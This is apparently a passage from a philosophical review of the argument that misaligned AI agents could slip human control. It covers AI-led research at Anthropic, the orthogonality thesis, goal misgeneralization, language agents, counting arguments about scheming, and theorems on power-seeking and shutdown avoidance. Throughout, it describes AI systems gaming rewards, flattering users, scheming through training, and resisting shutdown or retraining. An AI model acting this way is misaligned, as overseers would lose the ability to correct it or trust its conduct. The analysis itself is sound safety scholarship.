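Salib wrote that no known AI could improve itself. Since then, AI has taken over much more of the work of building AI. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

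Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. According to Mint, full autonomy means finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

The company compiled these figures from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly it advances. Even if AI writes code faster, the need for people to check it can limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

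Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee it, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. In their model, it happens when

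return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

Each of these quantities is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The estimated return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The estimated effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5. The remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

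They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The condition requires each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is only about 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

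This suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the calculation is rough. The estimate of how fast research effort grows leaves out the recent surge in AI labor. If effort is growing faster than estimated, the return to research is lower and the 15% threshold should be higher. On the other hand, the effect of each extra point is probably increasing. In one comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though shortages of computing power or data could prevent it.

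They also think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Some kinds of hacking are also easy to check, since an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't. Uneven progress could therefore still produce dangerous agents.

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that no AI system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement and that human researchers had made every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. The second claim is a poor guide to 2026 because Claude is doing a growing share of the work. But the first is consistent with Anthropic's report that no measured area is fully autonomous.

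Claude fits the definition of an agent that does not improve itself, because people assign and supervise the research it does at Anthropic to make its successors more capable. This classification becomes harder to defend as their instructions become more general. An agent that chose its own research problems and deployed the resulting models without human approval would no longer fit, even if a company had started it.

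Today's agents show little sign of refraining from self-improvement for Salib's reasons. Claude does a large and growing share of the work on its possible replacements. That doesn't refute Salib, who was writing about AIs that pursue their own goals. An agent's behavior on an assigned task may reveal little about what it would do without direction. But Claude's work on its possible replacements makes inability and human supervision better explanations than preference for why current agents don't improve themselves on their own initiative.

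## Orthogonality and the goals that training produces

Agents that don't improve themselves get their goals from the people who train and instruct them. Whether the Misalignment premise is true therefore depends on how often this process produces unacceptable goals. The version of the orthogonality thesis that is easiest to defend implies nothing about how often training produces such goals, though people often use the thesis to support the premise.

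### Three readings of orthogonality

Someone who accepts the thesis might mean any of these claims:

- Possibility: for almost any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it.
- No extra difficulty: a highly intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder to build than one with a sensible goal.
- Equal likelihood: the agents people build are about as likely to have one goal as another.

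Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, defends the possibility claim and a version of the claim about difficulty. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem, so it wouldn't have to be stupid or confused to pursue them. The exceptions are goals that nobody could work toward, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

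This argument is about planning, not training. An agent that wants paperclips can plan to make them as easily as another agent can plan to make chairs, but getting a machine to want paperclips might still be much harder than getting it to want something else. Arbital accepts that some designs can't have some goals, and that some goals may be much harder to build and test than others.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the entry, thought that 99% confidence in the strong version was far too high. He takes seriously the possibility that people can only train powerful systems to care about their own sensory inputs, because those are all that a training process can check. People might then be unable to build systems with goals that are good for humans, so a failure of orthogonality could make the danger worse.

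Orthogonality would make bad goals likely without further evidence only if it meant that all goals are equally likely, and few people defend that reading. Arbital's entry states that orthogonality doesn't imply anything about whether a researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips. Companies want agents that customers will pay for, and they train and test them with that in mind.

As Goertzel points out, the orthogonality thesis could be true but irrelevant. Knowing that a printer can print almost any sequence of letters doesn't help us predict which books a shop stocks. That depends on what authors write and what publishers think will sell. Similarly, to predict the goals of AI agents, we need to know what developers are trying to build, how they train it and which mistakes they catch before release.

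The argument about losing control needs some claim about likelihood, but a much weaker one than equal likelihood. Suppose companies develop 100 agents independently, and each has a 1% chance of ending up with unacceptable goals. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the 100 agents are all copies of one model, the chance stays at about 1%, but all 100 would be misaligned together. Even a low failure rate could therefore make the premise true, but the possibility claim doesn't show that the rate is as high as 1% or above any other threshold.

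### Müller and Cannon's charge, and Häggström's reply

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis can't support the standard argument for existential risk from AI, even if the thesis is true. They reduce that argument to two premises: the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

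In the singularity claim, "intelligence" means the general intelligence that humans have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An argument that combines the two claims is invalid because its main term changes meaning.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same.

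If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim looks doubtful. Chess programs are far better than any human at finding winning moves, but they don't model anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to consider the world outside the game and work out, for example, that it could win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon think that an agent able to do this could also ask whether winning at chess is worth it. They imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they see no principled reason for that limit.

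In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal. But until it changes that goal, it will use that goal to judge whether another would be better. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead based on which choice leads to more paperclips. It will usually keep its current goal, as Bostrom predicts in his argument for goal preservation.

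Bostrom allowed for cases in which an AI would give up its goal, and Häggström gives another. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first AI starts caring about ecosystems instead, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

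Häggström answers the claim that AlphaGo's successor can't have certain thoughts by distinguishing considering a statement from believing it. The AI can certainly consider the statement that killing all humans has "negative utility". If the phrase means fewer wins at Go, the AI will conclude that the statement is false. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the AI can agree that the statement is true and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

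Häggström thinks moral insight would change the AI's behavior only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out. He admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal of making paperclips, and a sufficiently intelligent AI couldn't if the Tall Order were true. Even if the Tall Order is true, people might not be safe, since the true morality could favor replacing them with something that experiences more pleasure.

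Most of Müller and Cannon's charge no longer applies once the argument drops the singularity claim. The seven premises don't mention superintelligence, so the argument can't switch between two meanings of "intelligence". The premises require an agent good enough at pursuing its goals to gain dangerous power, and Müller and Cannon accept orthogonality for that kind of intelligence. They say the main problem is then highly capable instrumental AI, which could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly. They allow that this might be a catastrophic risk.

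Part of Müller and Cannon's charge still holds, because they can ask why the agents described by the Agency premise wouldn't reconsider their goals. These agents understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them, so they must be able to think beyond their immediate task. The question is more pressing for language models, which can discuss ethics as readily as Go.

Häggström's answer is most convincing for an agent with one clear final goal. He suggests that people change their goals partly because they have no final goals or don't know what they are, which also makes them easy for others to influence. A trained agent might be in the same position, and might then abandon a bizarre goal after thinking about it, but it might also abandon a good one. It might also do damage before it reflects. So the possibility of reflection is a reason to doubt that an agent would pursue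 paperclips forever, but only a weak reason to expect the agents that companies release to have acceptable goals.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

In reinforcement learning, developers write a formula that rewards an agent for certain results, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. The agent can end up with an unintended goal whether or not the formula is correct.

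Reward misspecification occurs when an agent is rewarded for something other than what its developers wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. That face is about one block above the table when the red block is on top of the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down on the table. The agent learned to flip the block over because that was easier than stacking it.

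In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only under the conditions of training. Salib's key-collecting agent is one example. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe another, in which researchers trained an agent in a simple video game called Monster Gridworld. They wanted it to collect apples and avoid attacks by monsters, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. There were many monsters during training, so shields were useful. When the researchers moved the agent to a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were now useless. It had learned to treat shields as worth having for their own sake, rather than as a means of staying safe.

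A developer who watches the Lego agent for a minute will see the problem and can rewrite the formula. The shield collector is harder to detect, because during training it behaves like an agent with the right goal. The difference appears only when circumstances change, and that may happen after the agent is in use.

More worryingly, the shields also suggest that an agent might come to want power for its own sake if power helps it succeed at many different training tasks, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out. Such an agent would seek power even when power didn't help it get anything else it wanted.

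Neither kind of failure requires self-improvement or great intelligence. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) analyzes the dangers of designers accidentally specifying the wrong objective for language-based AI, and does not assume that the AI is as intelligent as a human. But both examples involve small agents making harmless mistakes. They show that training can produce goals that nobody intended, but few people would object strongly to an agent collecting shields, and the Misalignment premise also requires goals that people wouldn't accept.

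### Agents that take instructions in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe these failures to argue that a newer kind of AI, the language agent, mostly avoids them. A language agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and repeatedly prompts the model to choose what to do based on them. In one experiment, researchers placed language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up one day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbors to vote for him.

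People can tell a language agent to stack blocks in plain English, without writing a formula. If they write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", the model doesn't count turning a block upside down as success. A language agent can also distinguish means from ends, so being told to open chests with keys gives it no reason to hoard spare keys. And because the agent stores its goals and plans in English, people can read them and intervene if they find a plan to seize power.

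Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini adjust the last four of Carlsmith's six probabilities to illustrate how much this might matter. They assume that people will build artificial general intelligence, by which they mean an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

| Carlsmith's premise | His probability | After large reductions | After smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
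| Building systems that don't seek power will be much harder than building ones that do | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems will seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This will permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

They offer these numbers to illustrate how the argument might work, and readers shouldn't rely on them much. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that language agents should lower the risk by about a factor of ten, but the large reductions lower it by a factor of 200. Much of that reduction comes from the hope that people will find and disable dangerous agents, which is about correcting agents, not about their goals. If we keep the original 40% for disempowerment and apply the other large reductions, the result is about 0.5%.

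*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, instead rates the risk of goal misgeneralization as higher for language agents, because their objectives may be poorly defined or change over time. It also describes misalignment as more serious in agents than in chatbots, because agents act on their own over long periods and interact with other systems.

A bigger problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini is that somebody has to train the language model before anyone can give it instructions in English, and this training can go wrong in the familiar ways. Their own paper contains several examples:

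- Developers often train AI by rewarding answers or actions that human judges approve of. One agent that researchers trained this way was supposed to grasp a ball, and learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it had succeeded.
- Language models trained on human approval tend to give different answers depending on what they expect the user to think.
- OpenAI trained its model InstructGPT to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When someone asked how to steal without getting caught, it explained how, as though it had learned to be helpful whether or not the answer did harm.

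Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that a future model, which they call GPT-10, has goals of its own and secretly writes plans that promote them. They think it would struggle to do this inside a language agent, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. To pursue a plan over several days, it would have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

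This describes the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to act as agents, and routinely tell a model which tools it controls. Such a model can know that its answers have effects in the world, and its reward can be wrong in the same way as the reward for lifting the bottom of a Lego block. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly anticipated this. They warned that companies would have an incentive to invest in agents trained by reinforcement learning if those agents outperformed language agents, and suggested limiting reinforcement learning to narrow tasks.

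### Understanding a value and acting on it

One old worry about AI, found in many stories, is that a machine will do something terrible because it takes an instruction too literally. The case for language agents is still strong against this worry, because a model that can explain what people meant by an instruction is unlikely to make that mistake.

An AI agent might still understand an instruction and not care about it. Arbital's paperclip maker could predict very accurately what people would say about right and wrong, and still choose whichever action led to the most paperclips. Häggström's Go player could work out that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments than sparing them, and kill them anyway. Human con artists, likewise, often understand very well what their victims care about, which makes them more dangerous.

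Language models are less detached from human values than these imaginary agents. They are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people describe their values and act on them, and a model that learns to continue this writing also learns to imitate the behavior. It is probably also easier to train a system to pursue a goal if it already has a concept of that goal. The Lego agent had no concept of stacking, so its developers had to define it from scratch.

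But InstructGPT's advice on stealing is evidence that understanding why something is wrong isn't enough to stop a model from helping with it. The model could probably have explained why theft is wrong, but its training had made it helpful, and that determined what it did in that conversation.

An agent's goals also can't always be read from its memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument doesn't depend on language agents having real beliefs and desires, as long as they behave as though they do. By this standard, a sentence in the agent's memory states its goal only if the agent acts on it. If the memory contains "organize a party" but the agent does something else whenever it can, its behavior is better evidence of its goal. People who want to know whether a language agent has the goal they gave it therefore have to test it in a wide range of situations, as with any other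 trained system.

### Whether counting shows that bad goals are likely

These examples show that training sometimes produces the wrong goal. A different argument is that it usually will, because wrong goals far outnumber right ones.

Carlsmith gave a careful version in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, could have a reason to do this, since its developers might change its goal if it misbehaved. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. In that sense, more of the possible AIs that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers, so if nothing else favors non-schemers, training will probably produce a schemer.

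Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. Suppose researchers train a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the rest, so almost all such functions are useless at addition. Counting these functions would lead one to expect training to produce a network that can't add. In practice, networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

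This happens even though bad networks exist. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data. They found many that were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these networks but ended at one that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we learn nothing from counting unless we know which outcomes training favors. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

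- If you choose both ends of the line at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If you choose the midpoint of the line at random from inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone says how to choose the line, and a "random goal" is just as unclear without an account of how training chooses it. A similar question applies to some formal results about power, which count reward functions instead of goals.

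Defenders of counting can answer the addition example well by giving simple possibilities more weight than complicated ones. Addition is much simpler than most of the functions that match 992 examples, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. The same weighting is less reassuring about goals, because the simplest goals are unlikely to be the ones people want. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay adds that good behavior in training does little to rule out bad goals, since a capable schemer would behave well whatever its goal.

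This reply works only for an AI that can already deceive its trainers and has a reason to. The same commenter says that small game-playing agents are far from capable of such deception and doubts that scheming is a good way to think about current language models. For weaker agents, it makes more sense to look at what training has produced.

Those results are mixed. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. In a similar experiment, an agent trained to find cheese in a maze learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese had been. It still made this mistake when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during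 training. Simple fixes can work much better than a naive count of possible goals would suggest, but developers can't assume that they will.

Carlsmith prefers what he calls a "hazy" counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope object that the same argument would have applied to networks that fail on new data. That is true, but it would have been reasonable to take that possibility seriously before anyone had seen the results. The hazy argument is a reason to investigate, and evidence about training should quickly replace it.

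Belrose and Pope offer some evidence that scheming is unlikely. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This seems overconfident, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare, and a general tendency toward gradual change doesn't rule out sharp changes in a system capable of them.

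The opposite view, that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, is no better supported. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for claiming this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without real evidence. It objects that their book supports the claim with an analogy to evolution and gives no theory that data could test.

In a discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author argued that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA strings that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs. But evolution has produced legged animals many times, because legs are useful. A training process might favor AIs that don't harm people as strongly as evolution has favored legs, though the author thinks nobody knows how hard it would be to create such a process.

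The Misalignment premise could be true even if scheming is very rare, because an agent can have unacceptable goals without hiding them. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it might tell the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform any surgery. No hospital would accept this plan, and patients could die because of the system's misalignment. But Belrose and Pope don't expect the system to seek power by hacking its own server or blackmailing the hospital's managers, however many plans it considers.

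## What the formal results about power prove

According to the Usefulness premise, gaining or keeping power would help some misaligned agents achieve their goals. Nobody can list in advance all the goals that training might produce by mistake, so several researchers have tried to prove that power helps with most of the goals an agent could have.

A small example shows how such a proof works. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to shut down. Shutting down leads to one permanent state of the world, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. We give each of the four states a random reward drawn from the same range. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best one time in four. The rest of the time the agent does better by staying on, although nobody gave it a desire to survive. If staying on offered 99 states instead of three, shutting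 down would be best only one time in a hundred.

The example assumes that the agent always finds the best option and that every state is equally likely to have a high reward. Most of the disagreement about the formal results concerns the second assumption.

### The theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a general theory. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has:

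- a set of states, and a set of actions the agent can take in them;
- a probability, for each state and action, of moving to each possible next state;
- a reward for being in each state;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ times its value.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

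They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state *s*, and *V\**(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns starting from *s*. The E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front turns the total over all future steps into an average per step.

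In the example above, suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has stayed on will pick the highest of three such numbers, which is 3/4 on average, so its POWER is 3/4. An agent that has shut down gets the single number assigned to that state, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If we averaged only over reward functions that favor shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting permutations. A permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states. If the rewards for the four final states are 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 3 in six of them. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with another state's gives an assignment in which staying on is best. So shutdown can't be best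 in most of the permutations, whatever the rewards are.

The main theorem applies the same reasoning to whole futures. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and can reach the states on each side only by going that way. Suppose also that everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, once we relabel the states. Then for any reward function, going right is optimal for at least as many of its permutations as going left. Keeping options open "tends" to be optimal in this sense.

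Another result, about shutdown, applies to very patient agents, which maximize their average reward over the long run. Such an agent tends not to stay forever in any particular state, because there are usually many others. A robot in a room, for example, tends not to stay in the exact center forever. It can pass through the center and leave again, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. An agent that cares only about the next step has no such tendency. In the four-state example, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for whatever state comes next, and each would be higher half the time.

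Turner and colleagues proved only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half the permutations. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this bound to at least three quarters for a small environment from the original paper. They add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

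But the move that leads to more POWER isn't always the best move. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are random, the move to the state with less POWER is optimal two times out of three. Similarly, you can reach more places from a central train station than from your street, but going to the station first wastes time if you only want to visit a neighbor.

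The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. We wouldn't say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some ticket will win. Turner and colleagues imagine a state from which an agent can easily reach two others, and a second state from which it could reach three, though two of those three each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). The second state has more POWER, but an agent that will never find those actions can do more from the first. They therefore suggest another measure, based on the best policy the agent knows about. By this measure, an agent that doesn't improve itself can still gain power by learning how its surroundings work.

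"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power, because real agents can't observe everything and their policies are rarely optimal. It also notes that designers try to choose good rewards. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that patient agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

### Dreamland, and what permutations leave out

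Thorstad shows that these results depend heavily on how a model divides the world into states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. The agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If we replaced the shutdown state in the four-state example with 97 Dreamland states, entering Dreamland would be best 97 times out of 100.

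Anyone who accepts this result has to admit that developers could easily make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. A more natural reply is that a sensible agent would see the ways of counting sheep as much alike and wouldn't care how many there were. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but anyone who gives it can no longer rely on the kind of counting that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown. If 97 states can count for no more than one, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

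A defender of the theorem could still say that options are useful when the agent cares about the differences between them. That seems right, and it explains why money is more useful than a choice of sheep. But the theorem then needs a premise about what agents care about, and it was appealing because it seemed not to need one.

Thorstad also objects that permuting an agent's rewards is a poor guide to what that agent will do. An agent that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else will shut down, even though most permutations of its rewards would lead it to stay on. The permutations would matter if a small change in training could easily have produced them, but Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that he doesn't have those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options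 creates many more permutations in which he commits a crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so it can't show which goals training is likely to produce. Counting arguments about scheming have the same problem.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to fill this gap. They consider only the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal, which they call the training-compatible goals. In the coin game described earlier, the agent always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals.

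Training-compatible goals can assign any rewards to states the agent never visited, so a goal still fits the training if we permute those rewards. Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and can't reach any state it visited in training.

The proof swaps two rewards in an agent's goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 5 for shutting down and 1 for each visit to another state, which the agent can visit repeatedly. Suppose also that, after discounting, those visits are together worth three times the reward for one. Staying on is then worth 3 and shutting down is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying on is worth 15 and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent stays on. The new goal fits the training just as well as the original.

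If there are *n* states like this, each goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that favor staying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 75% with three such states, as in the four-state example, and 99% with 99.

Some of the assumptions make staying on look better. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let an agent keep receiving it after it shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent that kept running might only accumulate losses, and it could do better by shutting down. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and call for research that relaxes those assumptions.

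The most important assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of coming across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. You have probably never been in this situation, but you would walk away because you know that stealing is wrong. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to walk away from the albino snake than to steal it. Today's language models do much better because they learn general features of situations, such as what theft is.

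The coin game supports Thorstad here, even though the agent learned the wrong goal. If training had picked rewards for unfamiliar levels at random, the agent's behavior there would have followed no pattern. Instead it kept running to the right, because it had generalized from its training in the wrong way. To predict whether an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know which patterns it is likely to pick up, and the proof leaves this out.

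Krakovna and Kramar therefore only partly answer the complaint that permutations ignore training. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it, their result moves the idealization "from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". But they do identify a real danger, since good behavior in training leaves some of an agent's goals undetermined. Thorstad accepts a practical version of this worry. If current training includes few shutdown requests, adding more could make agents safer.

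### Which choices random desires favor

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He thinks it is fair to doubt that an agent's desires would be random, but he grants the assumption to see what follows. He asks whether Sia, given *n* options, is more than 1/*n* likely to choose a particular one.

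Like Thorstad, Gallow doesn't conclude that an agent would pursue power just because power is useful. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. If all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

We also can't assume that a superintelligence like Sia would have to sacrifice little to gain power. What counts as a sacrifice depends on what she wants, so this assumption is a claim about her desires. Someone who thinks she could want almost anything has no basis for that claim.

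Gallow finds that random desires make Sia more likely to choose:

- options that leave less to chance;
- options that preserve her present desires;
- options that give her more choices later.

Gallow finds no such bias toward the agent's own survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Having more choices later may coincide with survival or resources in a particular case, but it doesn't have to. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might *reduce* an agent's options, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

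These findings weaken later steps of the argument more than they weaken the Usefulness premise, which requires only that power would be useful to some misaligned agents. Gallow finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would be useful. Dangerous pursuit requires agents to seek power despite the drawbacks, and the claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires many agents to do so. Gallow shows that neither follows from usefulness.

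His results also bear on the problem that Bostrom's list includes cognitive enhancement as well as resources. A bias toward having more choices avoids this problem because it doesn't imply that an agent will try to improve itself, but it doesn't imply that the agent will seek resources either.

### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goals

Gallow's second bias matches Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but the reasoning behind that prediction can be disputed. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips on Monday and drops this goal on Tuesday. It makes no paperclips on Tuesday, but it no longer wants any, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. It is hard to say when the agent was irrational.

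Thorstad lists *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, among the works that challenge the usual argument that agents will resist shutdown.

A defender of goal preservation can reply that the agent makes its choice on Monday. If it still wants paperclips then, and can foresee that dropping the goal will lead to fewer of them, it has a reason to keep the goal. This reply works well when the agent deliberately chooses whether to change, but less well if the agent loses interest, because it then never makes a choice that its old goal could guide.

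When agents don't improve themselves, people make the most important changes to them. Suppose developers plan to retrain an agent on Tuesday. If it tries to stop them, it will do so on Monday, while it still has the goal it is protecting. The timing difficulty is therefore least convincing when developers plan to change an agent, which is the case that matters most for control.

### Four ways to compare power

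Most of the theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, and some assume a very particular environment. In a theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent distributes its resources among them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a result that doesn't depend on these assumptions.

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies which branch the agent takes at each of its choices. The strategy and the tree together determine the probability of every outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

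Tarsney assumes that the agent is an expected utility maximizer, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own ranking of outcomes. He also assumes that its utilities (the values it puts on outcomes) come from a random draw that satisfies three conditions:

- swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make an assignment more or less likely;
- the draw doesn't rule out any range of possible utilities;
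- the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others.

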